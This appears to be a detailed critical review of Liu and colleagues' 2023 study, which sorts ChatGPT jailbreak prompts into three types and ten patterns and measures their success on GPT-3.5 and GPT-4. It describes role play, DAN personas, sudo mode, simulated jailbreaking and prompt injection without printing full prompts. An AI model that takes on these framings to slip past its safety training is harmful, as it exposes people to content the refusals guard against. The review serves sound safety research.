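# Liu et al.'s 2023 classification of ChatGPT jailbreak prompts

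## How the study was made

In May 2023 ten researchers, seven of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, posted a study online of jailbreak prompts, which users write to make a chatbot give answers it would normally refuse. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 of these prompts into three types and ten patterns, then tried each one on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time. People had been jailbreaking chatbots for only a few months, and the group knew of no taxonomy or dataset they could reuse, so they did nearly everything themselves, including writing the test questions and judging the answers.

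### Why a chatbot refuses, and what a jailbreak prompt does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This stage doesn't teach the model to refuse requests. Developers teach that later, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they rate highly. OpenAI (2023) acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that a model trained with RLHF alone might still give advice on committing crimes, and might also refuse harmless requests. For GPT-4, the company therefore also had GPT-4 itself grade answers against a written rubric, with classes such as "refusal in the desired style" and "disallowed content". Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. OpenAI found GPT-4 82%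 less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests, but acknowledged in the same report that jailbreaks still existed.

A refusal learned this way is a tendency, and a request worded unlike those in training may get past it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* later explained that the company had trained models of that period either to comply fully or to refuse. With GPT-5, it switched to rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Liu and colleagues' study dates from before this change, when it was natural to label every answer yes or no.

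In the study, a jailbreak prompt is a reusable template with a slot for the user's question. In one example, the template puts the question in a fictional story, and ChatGPT answers it there even though it refuses the same question on its own. Liu and colleagues explain this by what the model "believes" about its situation, but that is a guess, because their experiment records only what ChatGPT wrote.

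People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection attacks, separate the two by what the attack tries to overcome. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training, while a prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, which works because models do not reliably tell trusted instructions from other text. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, though the answer may be harmless. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes an early real case, in which a start-up founder got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions. Some attacks are both. Liu and colleagues instead treat jailbreaking as a special kind of prompt injection. This difference has little effect on their results, since they were testing whether the models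 would refuse.

### One website, 78 prompts

The best-known jailbreak prompts of early 2023 formed a family called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". The Washington Post traced it to a Reddit post of December 2022, in which a 22-year-old student asked ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working, and they suspected OpenAI of blocking it. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which had appeared by February, added a game that threatened ChatGPT with penalties for dropping the role.

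Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, collected jailbreak prompts on a website, Jailbreak Chat (jailbreakchat.com). *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, described how the site worked. Albert posted prompts from Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own. Visitors could add theirs, try other people's, and vote prompts up or down according to how well they worked.

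All 78 prompts in the study came from this one site. Liu and colleagues considered it reliable and noted its claim to hold the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet, citing Albert's personal homepage. They reviewed the site's posts from 11 February 2023 onwards and kept every prompt written specifically to get round ChatGPT's safety measures. The end date for the collection is 27 April in the preprint's introduction but 5 May in the later workshop paper.

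The 78 prompts are nearly all of Jailbreak Chat, so the selection can hardly have removed many. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) independently collected prompts from the same site and counted 79, dated February to May 2023, after which the site stopped updating.

Researchers often describe such prompts as "in the wild", and users did write these for their own purposes rather than for a laboratory test. But the prompts are not a cross-section of what people were typing into ChatGPT. A prompt reached Jailbreak Chat only if someone thought it worth sharing and Albert or a visitor posted it, which favours prompts that had worked for someone. Much of the sharing also happened elsewhere. Shen and colleagues, who used the site as one of 14 sources, found that Reddit and the chat platform Discord carried between 62% and 100% of shared jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to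 August 2023. Albert did draw on Reddit, but the study's findings about which patterns were common are safest read as applying only to Jailbreak Chat.

Liu and colleagues list 25 February 2023 as the "creation time" of DAN 5.0, DAN 7.0 and DAN 8.6, although the Washington Post had already described DAN 5.0 in mid-February. The listed creation times appear to be the dates on which the prompts reached the site.

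### Forty questions and 31,200 queries

The preprint has three research questions: how many types of prompt can jailbreak a model, how capable the prompts are, and how strong ChatGPT's protection against them is. Liu et al. answered the first by sorting the prompts. For the other two, they needed requests that ChatGPT was supposed to refuse, so they condensed OpenAI's usage policy into eight prohibited scenarios.

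| Prohibited scenario | What the policy disallowed, in brief |
|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Malware; activities causing physical or economic harm |
| Harmful content | Exploitation of children, hate, harassment, violence |
| Fraudulent or deceptive activities | Scams, plagiarism, disinformation, spam |
| Adult content | Sexually arousing material, sexual services, dating apps |
| Political campaigning or lobbying | High-volume or targeted campaign material, advocacy chatbots |
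| Violating privacy | Tracking without consent, facial recognition of private individuals, unlawful disclosure of personal data |
| Unlawful practices | Unauthorised legal or financial advice, unqualified medical advice |
| High-risk government decision-making | Use in law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum |

Liu et al. chose to group the uses restricted by OpenAI's policy into eight scenarios. For instance, they put legal, financial and medical advice under one heading, "unlawful practices". Shen and colleagues also worked from OpenAI's policy but arrived at 13 scenarios.

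The authors then wrote five questions for each scenario, 40 in all. They print one example per scenario, and most are plainly requests for help with something the policy rules out. Two are doubtful. The political example is about how best to target young voters, and the government one is about police methods that respect constitutional rights. OpenAI had disallowed campaign products and the use of its models in high-risk government decisions, but a general question about either subject is not obviously a breach, and a model that answers it may be behaving normally. This weakness in the design affects a quarter of the scenarios.

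From here the size of the experiment is plain multiplication:

- 78 prompts × 40 questions = 3,120 combined questions
- 3,120 × 5 repeats × 2 models = 31,200 queries in the preprint
- 3,120 × 5 repeats × 4 model snapshots = 62,400 queries in the workshop paper

Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that the prompts "can consistently evade the restrictions in 40 use-case scenarios". The 40 is a count of questions, five for each of eight scenarios, but readers sometimes mistake it for a success rate of 40%. The mistake is easy to make because "scenario" means one of the 40 questions here and one of the eight categories elsewhere in the paper.

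The study used five repeats because the models' answers vary. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment) and then draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The authors kept the default temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model can refuse a text on one try and answer the same text on the next.

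Temperature is a setting in OpenAI's programming interface, whose documentation the authors cite, so "ChatGPT" in the title presumably means the models and not the public website, which could have had further safeguards. The queries cost $402.21 for an estimated 10 million tokens, or about 320 tokens per query. That seems low for a template, a question and an answer, because the jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' larger collection averaged 555 tokens without a question. Either the prompts on Albert's site were shorter or the estimate is rough.

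Liu et al. also asked the 40 questions without any jailbreak prompt, again five times each, as a baseline. These 200 queries per model are in addition to the totals above.

People judged the answers by hand. For the preprint, they decided whether each answer breached the prohibited scenario. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, the 2024 workshop paper by Liu, Deng and colleagues, specifies that three authors labelled the answers without checking whether they were accurate or feasible. If all three judged every answer, the preprint alone required 93,600 judgements. The team gave content warnings at each stage, let people opt out, and offered counselling afterwards.

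### From preprint to workshop paper

The study exists in two main versions, and people who cite it do not always say which they mean. Liu and colleagues posted the preprint on 23 May 2023 and revised it on 10 March 2024, apparently lightly, since its online record lists both files at 460 KB. They presented the workshop paper under its new title on 15 July 2024 at SEA4DQ, a workshop on software engineering and data quality held in Porto de Galinhas, Brazil. They report that the preprint had 171 citations by then.

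The retitled version mainly adds a comparison over time, between an earlier and a later snapshot (a dated, fixed version of a model) of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The authors reworded the third research question to ask how the effectiveness of jailbreak prompts changes as ChatGPT evolves. The paper is inconsistent about which snapshots they used. The methods section lists 0301 as both the earlier and the later version of GPT-3.5, while the findings listed in the introduction give 0301 and 0613 for GPT-3.5, and 0314 and 0613 for GPT-4. The introduction is probably right, because it lists two different snapshots for each model and because the numbers are dates in 2023 (1 March, 14 March, 13 June) that fit the "3-month period" in the abstract.

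The prompts stayed the same. Collection had ended by 5 May, so the June snapshots were tested only on templates that had been public for at least five weeks, not on any that users wrote in response to the new versions. The workshop paper also omits some of the preprint's material, including a comparison of ChatGPT's restrictions with penalties under US law and a long discussion of prevention, which its conclusion still mentions.

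### The authors' own list of weaknesses

Liu and colleagues name four threats to the validity of their results, and the workshop paper lists them in shorter form. The first is the randomness of the models, which they address by repeating each query five times. This works reasonably well for totals over thousands of queries but gives weak evidence about any single pairing of prompt and question. A pairing that succeeds half the time will still show five successes or none in about one case in 16. Repeating queries also does not address the choice of questions, and each scenario has only five.

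That choice is the second threat. No dataset of prohibited questions existed, so Liu et al. had to write their own. They say that three of them discussed and carefully designed the five questions for each scenario. Discussion can catch a badly worded question, but it evidently did not lead them to drop the two doubtful examples above.

Liu et al. had no ready-made dataset of jailbreak prompts, and they relied on a single site for theirs. Their only defence of this choice is that other prompts they found on the internet were "to some extent" similar. This may well be true, given how freely users copied and reworded each other's work, but Liu et al. offer no measurement of the similarity.

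The last threat is subjectivity in the labelling. Three authors worked individually using open coding, in which researchers read material and develop categories from it. This method suits sorting prompts into patterns. For yes-or-no verdicts on thousands of answers, readers would want to know how often the three agreed before settling their differences, but the authors do not report this in either version. Shen and colleagues did report agreement for a simpler task, telling jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones in a sample of 400. Their three labellers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

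## The three types and ten patterns

Liu and colleagues sorted the 78 prompts at two levels. The lower level has ten patterns, each a single technique, such as asking the model to play a character. The upper level has three types, which they call "strategies" in the workshop paper. A prompt can belong to several patterns and types at once, and most of the 78 show at least two patterns.

### Two tests and three types

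The types are defined mainly by whether the user changes the context of the conversation, so that it is no longer a plain exchange of question and answer, and whether the user changes the conversation's intention. By "intention" Liu and colleagues seem to mean the task given to the model, since the user's real aim, to get an answer that the model should refuse to give, is the same throughout.

In pretending, the context changes but the intention does not. The authors' example is a role-playing game. The conversation is now a game, but inside it the user still asks the prohibited question and the model still answers it. In attention shifting, both change. The user asks for something other than an answer, such as the next part of a story, and the model gives the prohibited information away while writing it. (The name is a metaphor. Language models do have a component called attention, but the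 study did not look inside the models.)

Privilege escalation does not fit on this grid. The user attacks the model's rules, for example by announcing a special mode in which the usual rules don't apply, and then asks the question openly. Liu et al. define this type by its target and the other two by what happens to the conversation, so a prompt can easily be both privilege escalation and pretending, as when the user invents a character with special rights.

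By the definitions, no prompt should count as both pretending and attention shifting, because pretending keeps the intention the same and attention shifting changes it. Yet Liu et al. gave both labels to most of their attention-shifting prompts. This makes sense only if the labels describe parts of a prompt, so that one sentence sets up a character and another sets a different task. Liu et al. call their scheme a "composition model" at one point in the preprint, which fits this reading, although they word the definitions as if each covered a whole prompt.

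Liu et al. also write that with pretending prompts, the model is "aware" that it is answering a question inside a game, while with attention-shifting prompts it "may be unaware" that it is revealing anything. Like their remark about what ChatGPT "believes", this is a guess, so it cannot be used to test which of the two types a prompt belongs to.

### The ten patterns

Liu and colleagues describe each pattern in one line of a table, and most of the descriptions end with a similar phrase about outputs that someone can exploit. Fuller definitions are available for the patterns they borrowed from Learn Prompting, an online prompt-writing guide founded by Sander Schulhoff.

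Pretending has three patterns. In character role play, the user gives the model a persona to answer in. In research experiment, the user presents the request as part of a study or a test. In assumed responsibility, the user tells the model that it has a duty to answer. Schulhoff's *Alignment Hacking* describes a user who objects to the model's warnings and reminds it that its only job is to do as asked. In the workshop paper, Liu and colleagues use the label more loosely, for the responsibility that comes with a role. For example, casting the model as a doctor also gives it a doctor's duties. On that reading, nearly any role brings a responsibility with it.

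The four attention-shifting patterns each replace the question with a different task:

- In text continuation, the user supplies the start of a passage and asks the model to carry on.
- In program execution, the user asks the model to work out what a piece of code would produce, with the prohibited question as the code's input.
- Translation hides the request in a translation task. The authors describe a prompt that sets up a scene in one language and gets its result in another.
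- Logical reasoning is the least clear. Schulhoff describes a user who tells the model to keep strictly to logic, which leaves ethical considerations out. The preprint's definition is a prompt that "requires logical reasoning", but in the workshop paper this has become a prompt that needs "coherent dialogue", which could describe almost any conversation.

Privilege escalation covers three patterns. In sudo mode, the user tells the model that it has entered a mode with higher rights. The pattern is named after a command on Unix-like computers that lets a permitted user run commands with such rights. Schulhoff, in *Authorized User*, also includes an invented "kernel mode" here, named after the core of an operating system. Schulhoff's example of superior model is a user who claims to be a more advanced AI with authority over the one in the conversation. Liu and colleagues apply the same label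 to a prompt in which ChatGPT itself takes on the special status. In simulate jailbreaking, the user has the model act out being jailbroken.

### A tutorial page as the starting point

Three of the authors sorted the prompts by open coding. Each first assigned the prompts to eight patterns taken from what the authors call a "technical report". They met to compare results and settle differences, then merged some categories, added others and classified all the prompts again. After a second comparison, they agreed on ten patterns and grouped them into the three types.

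The technical report is Learn Prompting's tutorial *Jailbreaking*, which the site's editors have since changed. An early copy, with a note dated 4 February 2023, has eight patterns and is probably close to what the authors read. Schulhoff's August 2024 version has a ninth heading, for DAN, and by March 2025 the site had split the material over several pages. Anyone who follows the study's footnote today will therefore not find the list the study started from.

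The table compares the early copy with the finished classification. The last column gives the number of prompts showing each pattern.

| Pattern | Group on Learn Prompting, early 2023 | Type in the study | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | Pretending | 70 |
| Assumed responsibility | Alignment hacking | Pretending | 62 |
| Research experiment | Alignment hacking | Pretending | 2 |
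| Text continuation | Not on the page | Attention shifting | 3 |
| Logical reasoning | Alignment hacking | Attention shifting | 2 |
| Program execution | Not on the page | Attention shifting | 2 |
| Translation | Not on the page | Attention shifting | 1 |
| Superior model | Authorized user | Privilege escalation | 10 |
| Sudo mode | Authorized user | Privilege escalation | 2 |
| Simulate jailbreaking | A heading of its own | Privilege escalation | 2 |

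Seven of the ten pattern names were already on the page. The page's eighth pattern, "simple pretending", involved getting ChatGPT to discuss events it would normally say it could not know about. Liu et al. dropped it as a pattern and used "pretending" as the name of a type. They also renamed the "authorized user" group "privilege escalation" and added simulate jailbreaking to it.

In the tutorial, "alignment hacking" meant persuading the model that answering is the best thing it can do for the user. Liu and colleagues split this group, moving two of its patterns to pretending and a third, logical reasoning, to attention shifting. Placing logical reasoning there is doubtful by their own criteria, because a user who tells the model to be strictly logical still asks the question and still wants it answered.

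In the workshop paper, the authors claim to have built the first taxonomy of jailbreak prompts. That is fair if it means the first in a research paper, but the tutorial had already sorted patterns into groups, and 150 of the 156 labels the coders assigned use its names. The authors added three rare patterns and the two tests. They probably also took their view of jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection from the tutorial, since Learn Prompting defines it that way in very similar words.

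### Counting the prompts

The number of prompts per pattern can be calculated from the preprint's results. Each prompt produced 25 attempts in each prohibited scenario (five questions, five times each), so the 1,750 attempts listed for character role play must come from 70 prompts. A figure in the workshop paper gives the same counts, which add up to 156, an average of two labels per prompt.

The pretending type has 76 prompts in both versions of the paper, or 97% of the collection, and privilege escalation has 14. Attention shifting has five in the preprint (6.41%) and six in the workshop paper's figure. Six fits the pattern counts better. The attention-shifting patterns have eight labels in total, and Liu and colleagues mention one prompt that has three of them. If the other five labels each belong to a different prompt, there are six prompts in all.

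The same figure divides the collection like this:

- pretending only: 58
- pretending and privilege escalation: 13
- pretending and attention shifting: 5
- privilege escalation only: 1
- attention shifting only: 1

The text of the workshop paper, however, swaps two of the totals. It lists 14 prompts under attention shifting and five under privilege escalation, and the first numbered finding repeats the mistake as 18% and 8%. These totals cannot be right, because the superior model pattern alone has ten prompts, so privilege escalation must have at least ten, and eight labels cannot cover 14 attention-shifting prompts. The preprint has the totals the right way round, so it and the figure are better sources for these shares.

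The text also gives the wrong counts for how the pretending patterns overlap. It lists 18 prompts with only role play, ten with only assumed responsibility, one with only research experiment, 51 with role play and responsibility, and one with all three. These add up to 81, but the type has only 76 prompts. The figure shows 12 with only role play, four with only responsibility, two with only research experiment, and 58 with both role play and responsibility, which add up to the correct total. By the figure's counts, at least 74% of the collection combines patterns, slightly more than the 71% the authors report.

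### What a category with 97% of the prompts can show

Pretending appears in 76 of the 78 prompts, so the label gives very little information about any one of them. Liu and colleagues attribute its popularity partly to its power to mislead the model, but the two prompts without it are too few to show what pretending adds.

Their other explanation is that pretending is easy, while the other types require special knowledge, such as a second language for translation or some computer science for sudo mode. This may be true of whoever first wrote a prompt, but the prompts are reusable templates, and copying one takes no such knowledge. Copying could explain much of the 97%, since the collection includes at least four versions of DAN.

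The combinations are more informative. Of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts, 13 also use pretending, which shows that users rarely claimed authority without also setting up some fiction around the claim. This is the best argument for allowing several labels per prompt. With only one label, the coders would have had to decide whether a character with special rights is mainly a character or mainly a claim of authority, and they could not have recorded both.

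The drawback is that some labels hardly differ in practice. Of the 62 prompts with assumed responsibility, 58 also have role play, so any difference in success rate between the two patterns comes from the small minority of prompts that have only one of them.

### Hard cases

Liu and colleagues say that two of the prompts do not rely on pretending. One of these asks ChatGPT to "simulate" a developer mode in which OpenAI's content rules no longer apply. They classify it under the "superior model" pattern, which is a form of privilege escalation. But the prompt also fits their definition of pretending, because simulating a mode changes the context while the user's question stays the same. "Sudo mode" and "simulate jailbreaking" would also have been reasonable labels.

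The other prompt first asks the model to "imagine" that a piece of code exists, then to guess its output. In everyday English, both prompts ask the model to pretend, which would make the share of pretending 100%. The authors evidently mean something narrower, probably a role or a fictional scene, but they don't include this in the definition.

Their main worked example is hard to classify for a different reason. The user describes a fictional scientist carrying out an experiment and puts the prohibited question into the scientist's speech. This could be role play, because the model speaks for a character. It could be research experiment, since the authors attribute its success to the question becoming the experiment's research objective. It could also be text continuation, because the model carries on a scene the user began, and the prompt would then belong to attention shifting as well.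 In the workshop paper, the authors cite it as a combination of role play and assumed responsibility and don't mention research experiment or text continuation.

DAN falls between two types. It is role play because it is a persona, but the persona's defining feature is freedom from the rules, and Liu et al. call direct attacks on the rules privilege escalation. The nearest example in the workshop paper, an invented language model with no restrictions, appears under pretending. Schulhoff had the same problem with his tutorial and gave DAN a separate heading. If every persona free of rules counted as privilege escalation, that type would probably contain far more than 14 prompts.

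Three careful readers could easily disagree about cases like these. Liu and colleagues report that the three coders reached a consensus but, as with the verdicts on answers, give no figure for agreement. The coders may have agreed on nearly every prompt before reaching it, or on little more than half, and another team working from the one-line definitions might arrive at different counts. Role play would surely remain dominant despite some disagreement, but the small patterns might not survive it, since moving a single prompt would halve the count for research experiment or leave translation with none.

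The authors also developed the categories on the same 78 prompts that they then counted, so they had no new prompts to test them on. They accept part of this criticism. Although they list among their contributions a model that "encompasses all existing prompts", they write later in the preprint that there are probably jailbreak methods they do not know of. They call for a top-down taxonomy, derived from principles rather than examples, and suggest adapting the way security researchers classify malware.

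### "Privilege escalation" in this study and elsewhere

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining rights on a system beyond those its owner granted, as when someone with an ordinary account obtains an administrator's powers. Liu and colleagues use the term in this sense in the preprint's introduction, where they explain that jailbreaking originally meant exploiting software flaws to escalate privileges. In their jailbreak type of the same name, the user gains no new rights, and the prompt merely contains a claim of authority. Learn Prompting notes that nobody actually gave the user permission in the superior model pattern. Its old heading, "authorized user", was less likely to mislead, though "supposedly authorized user" would have been better still.

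Two papers from 2026 use the term "privilege escalation" more broadly. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) divides attacks on applications built around language models into seven stages. The attacker first gets text into the model's input and then jailbreaks the model, a stage the paper calls privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no user accounts or administrator rights in the usual sense, and use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to do things it can do but has been trained or instructed to refuse. By this definition, all 78 of Liu and colleagues' prompts attempt privilege escalation, not just 14.

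In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) objects that writers use the phrase for two different things, and separates them. "Alignment bypass" means getting past a model's refusal training or its instructions. McHugh puts both DAN and developer mode here, which drops Liu and colleagues' distinction between a persona and a claim of authority. "Capability abuse" means steering an AI agent into misusing access it already has, for instance to email or files. McHugh's example is EchoLeak, which extracted data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant through access Copilot legitimately had. This kind of attack need not overcome any refusal, and it has no counterpart among the 78 prompts, which users wrote to get answers from a chatbot.

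## How often the prompts worked, from one ChatGPT version to the next

### What counted as a success

Liu and colleagues counted any coherent answer with disallowed content as a success, even if it was wrong or useless, so the success rate mostly measures how often the model failed to refuse.

Some researchers now use a stricter standard for success. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, count a jailbreak only if the model understood the original question and answered it completely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026; a different Liu), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. Checking by hand, they found that a widely used method with GPT-4 as the judge overestimated success by 27% on average. A stricter standard would probably lower the 2023 rates too, but the 27% figure doesn't apply to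 them because they came from human labellers.

Jailbreaking can also make a model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. If weaker models generally lose more, the jailbroken answers in Liu et al.'s 2023 study may often have been poor, and its labels would not have shown this.

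### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the preprint

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues report that jailbreak prompts succeeded in 13,603 of 15,600 attempts on GPT-3.5 (87.2%) and 11,638 of 15,600 on GPT-4 (74.6%). Without a jailbreak prompt, 58 of 200 attempts on GPT-4 succeeded (29%).

The preprint's text gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate, but its tables show that this is GPT-3.5's rate. The introduction gives a different figure, 86.3%, which matches no overall total in the tables.

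| Prohibited scenario | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning or lobbying | 100% | 100% | 25 of 25 |
| High-risk government decision-making | 100% | 100% | 25 of 25 |
| Fraudulent or deceptive activities | 87.7% | 76.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Violating privacy | 86.4% | 70.1% | 1 of 25 |
| Illegal activities | 86.3% | 69.6% | 0 of 25 |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 69.4% | 5 of 25 |
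| Unlawful practices | 79.3% | 65.9% | 1 of 25 |
| Harmful content | 73.4% | 45.2% | 1 of 25 |

The first two rows distort the averages. GPT-4 answered every political and government question even without a jailbreak prompt, so there was no refusal for a prompt to overcome. Liu et al. say that they will draw no conclusions about these scenarios, but they still include them in the totals. Without them, the rates are:

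- GPT-3.5: (13,603 − 3,900) ÷ 11,700 = 82.9%
- GPT-4: (11,638 − 3,900) ÷ 11,700 = 66.1%
- GPT-4 baseline: (58 − 50) ÷ 150 = 5.3%

This correction lowers the success rates but makes the prompts' effect look larger relative to the baseline. Jailbreak prompts raised the success rate on GPT-4 to about 2.6 times the baseline across all eight scenarios, and to about 12 times across the six in which GPT-4 usually refused.

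Liu et al. report that GPT-4 stopped 15.5% of jailbreak attempts, but this figure averages the relative drops in all eight scenarios, two of which are zero. In the other six scenarios combined, about 20% fewer attempts succeeded against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5. The largest drop was for harmful content, which Liu et al. attribute to GPT-4's better grasp of meaning. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had given GPT-4 extra training to refuse such requests, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

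### The DAN series

Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN, with 200 attempts for each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. Each count includes 50 successes in the two unrestricted scenarios. Without those scenarios, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts (29%), while the other three succeeded in 146, 147 and 150.

The authors' explanation is that OpenAI gradually noticed the older versions and began to block them, which pushed users to write new ones. This fits press accounts of how the series developed. But the authors have no earlier measurement of DAN 5.0, so they can't show that its success rate fell. Users may instead have improved the wording. The success rate also shows only one large change, between DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0, and the site lists both versions under the same date.

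### Did some patterns work better than others?

In the preprint, the simulate jailbreaking pattern had the highest success rate at 93.5%, just ahead of superior model (93.3%) and research experiment (92.8%). Program execution had the lowest at 69.0%. Liu and colleagues say the top two patterns claim the highest level of access and combine that claim with pretending.

The evidence for this is weak. Simulate jailbreaking and research experiment have only two prompts each, and simulate jailbreaking had three more successes in 400 attempts. Pretending cannot explain much either, since 76 of the 78 prompts use it. Liu et al. did not test the same prompt with and without a pattern, which they would have had to do to find out what the pattern contributes.

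There is also a problem with the table behind the ranking. Its totals are the right size for one model, with 1,750 role-play attempts per scenario where two models would make 3,500. But the numbers fit neither model:

- **GPT-4:** The table has 1,519 adult-content successes for role play alone. GPT-4 had only 1,354 for all 78 prompts.
- **GPT-3.5:** This model had 1,546 successes for unlawful practices, and the table gives role play 1,284 of them. The remaining 262 would have to come from the eight prompts without role play, which had only 200 attempts.

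Even taken at face value, the three lowest rankings seem to reflect a single weak prompt. The patterns ranked lowest are text continuation, logical reasoning and program execution. All three include a prompt that asks ChatGPT to guess the output of some code. For illegal activities, text continuation succeeded in 56 of 75 attempts, and logical reasoning and program execution each succeeded in 31 of 50. These totals are exactly what we would see if the shared prompt worked six times out of 25 and every other prompt in the three patterns worked every time. The results for individual questions fit this explanation too.

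The same prompt probably explains why Liu et al. found logical reasoning to be the least consistent pattern. For each question, they report the average number of successes out of five, with a measure of spread. For several questions, the entry for logical reasoning is 2.5 ± 2.5. The pattern had two prompts, so one succeeded all five times and the other never did. Liu et al. treat the spread as a sign that ChatGPT behaved unpredictably, but in these cases each prompt gave the same result every time.

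### Three months later

For the workshop paper, Liu and colleagues ran the 78 prompts on later snapshots and report average success rates of 53.08% on GPT-3.5 and 30.20% on GPT-4. They don't give the counts behind these averages or say whether they include government decisions, where both models still answered every time. In the sentence that reports the averages, they also label the GPT-3.5 snapshot 0314, which is a GPT-4 number, adding to the paper's confusion over snapshots.

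The patterns ranked very differently on GPT-4. Simulate jailbreaking, first in the preprint, was last at 19%. Text continuation was first at about 40% and logical reasoning second at 34%, up from eighth and ninth. On GPT-3.5, research experiment led with 82%, and program execution rose from last to third. Most of these patterns had only one to three prompts, so the rankings probably reflect how particular prompts fared against particular snapshots more than how well the techniques work in general.

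The authors measure the change between snapshots with Cliff's delta. This statistic compares every result from the earlier snapshot with every result from the later one. It is the share of pairs in which the earlier result is higher, minus the share in which the later result is higher, and it runs from −1 to 1. Here each result is either a success (1) or a failure (0), which makes the formula very simple. If *p* is the earlier success rate and *q* the later one, then:

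delta = *p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*

A delta of 0.52 means that the success rate fell by 52 percentage points. For GPT-4, several of the workshop paper's deltas match the preprint's counts. The success rate for adult content fell from 69.4% to 17.2%, which gives the listed 0.52, and the deltas for illegal activities (0.56), privacy (0.50) and harmful content (0.42) also match. The GPT-3.5 deltas match less closely. For harmful content, the preprint's rates give 0.45, but the workshop paper lists 0.51.

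Liu et al. define a positive delta as a loss of effectiveness but misread some positive deltas as gains. For example, they write that jailbreak prompts became more likely to produce harmful answers about fraud on GPT-3.5 and about political campaigning on GPT-4. The average deltas are 0.36 and 0.28, so the prompts had become less effective in both cases. Of the 160 combinations of pattern, scenario and model, only nine have a negative delta, and the lowest is −0.12.

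The baselines also changed. Without a jailbreak prompt, the earlier snapshots always gave disallowed answers to the political campaigning questions, but the later ones never did, so a jailbreak prompt was now needed to get one. With the jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 still answered about 72% of the time, judging by the delta.

Some of the baseline figures are unreliable, however. For fraud on GPT-4, the authors report no successes on either snapshot, yet list a delta of 0.16 instead of zero. In the introduction, they also give baselines for adult content of 39% on GPT-4 and 29% on GPT-3.5. These are the averages for all eight scenarios, with the two models swapped.

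### Other tests from 2023

Other researchers also found that jailbreak prompts worked less often in June 2023 than in March, though not always. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) reused 77 of the 78 templates with 100 questions, most of them from other sources. An average of 51.55 templates worked per question on the March snapshot of GPT-3.5, compared with 22.38 on the June snapshot. They set the models to give the same answer every time and counted partial compliance as success, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

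Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, tested only the most upvoted prompt on Jailbreak Chat, using 100 sensitive questions. The prompt lost most of its effect on GPT-4 but hardly any on GPT-3.5. Without the prompt, GPT-4 also answered fewer of the questions, down from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5 answered more, up from 2% to 8%.

| Test | Model | March 2023 snapshot | June 2023 snapshot |
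|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 78 prompts | GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 53.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, 78 prompts | GPT-4 | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, 77 prompts | GPT-3.5 | 66.9% | 29.1% |
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou, one prompt | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 96% |
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou, one prompt | GPT-4 | 78% | 31% |

Success rates on GPT-3.5 fell steeply in the two larger tests, while the single popular prompt kept working. These results are compatible, because the average over dozens of prompts can fall a long way while the best ones, which matter more to someone trying to misuse a model, still succeed. Yu and colleagues found this pattern on the June snapshot, where their most effective template still worked on 99 of the 100 questions.

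Shen et al. found no such fall for the prompts they had collected from larger online communities, which worked about equally well on the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5. Those prompts stopped working only on the November snapshot, which refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they were placed inside one of these prompts. It was evidently reacting to the template rather than the question, and Shen et al. suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

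*MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the preprint, reports much lower success rates. In tests of 85 prompts, drawn partly from the preprint, the rates were 21.12% for GPT-3.5, 7.13% for GPT-4, 0.63% for Microsoft's Bing Chat and 0.40% for Google's Bard. In the same four scenarios (adult content, harmful content, privacy and illegal activities), the preprint's rates were 82.6% for GPT-3.5 and 63.6% for GPT-4.

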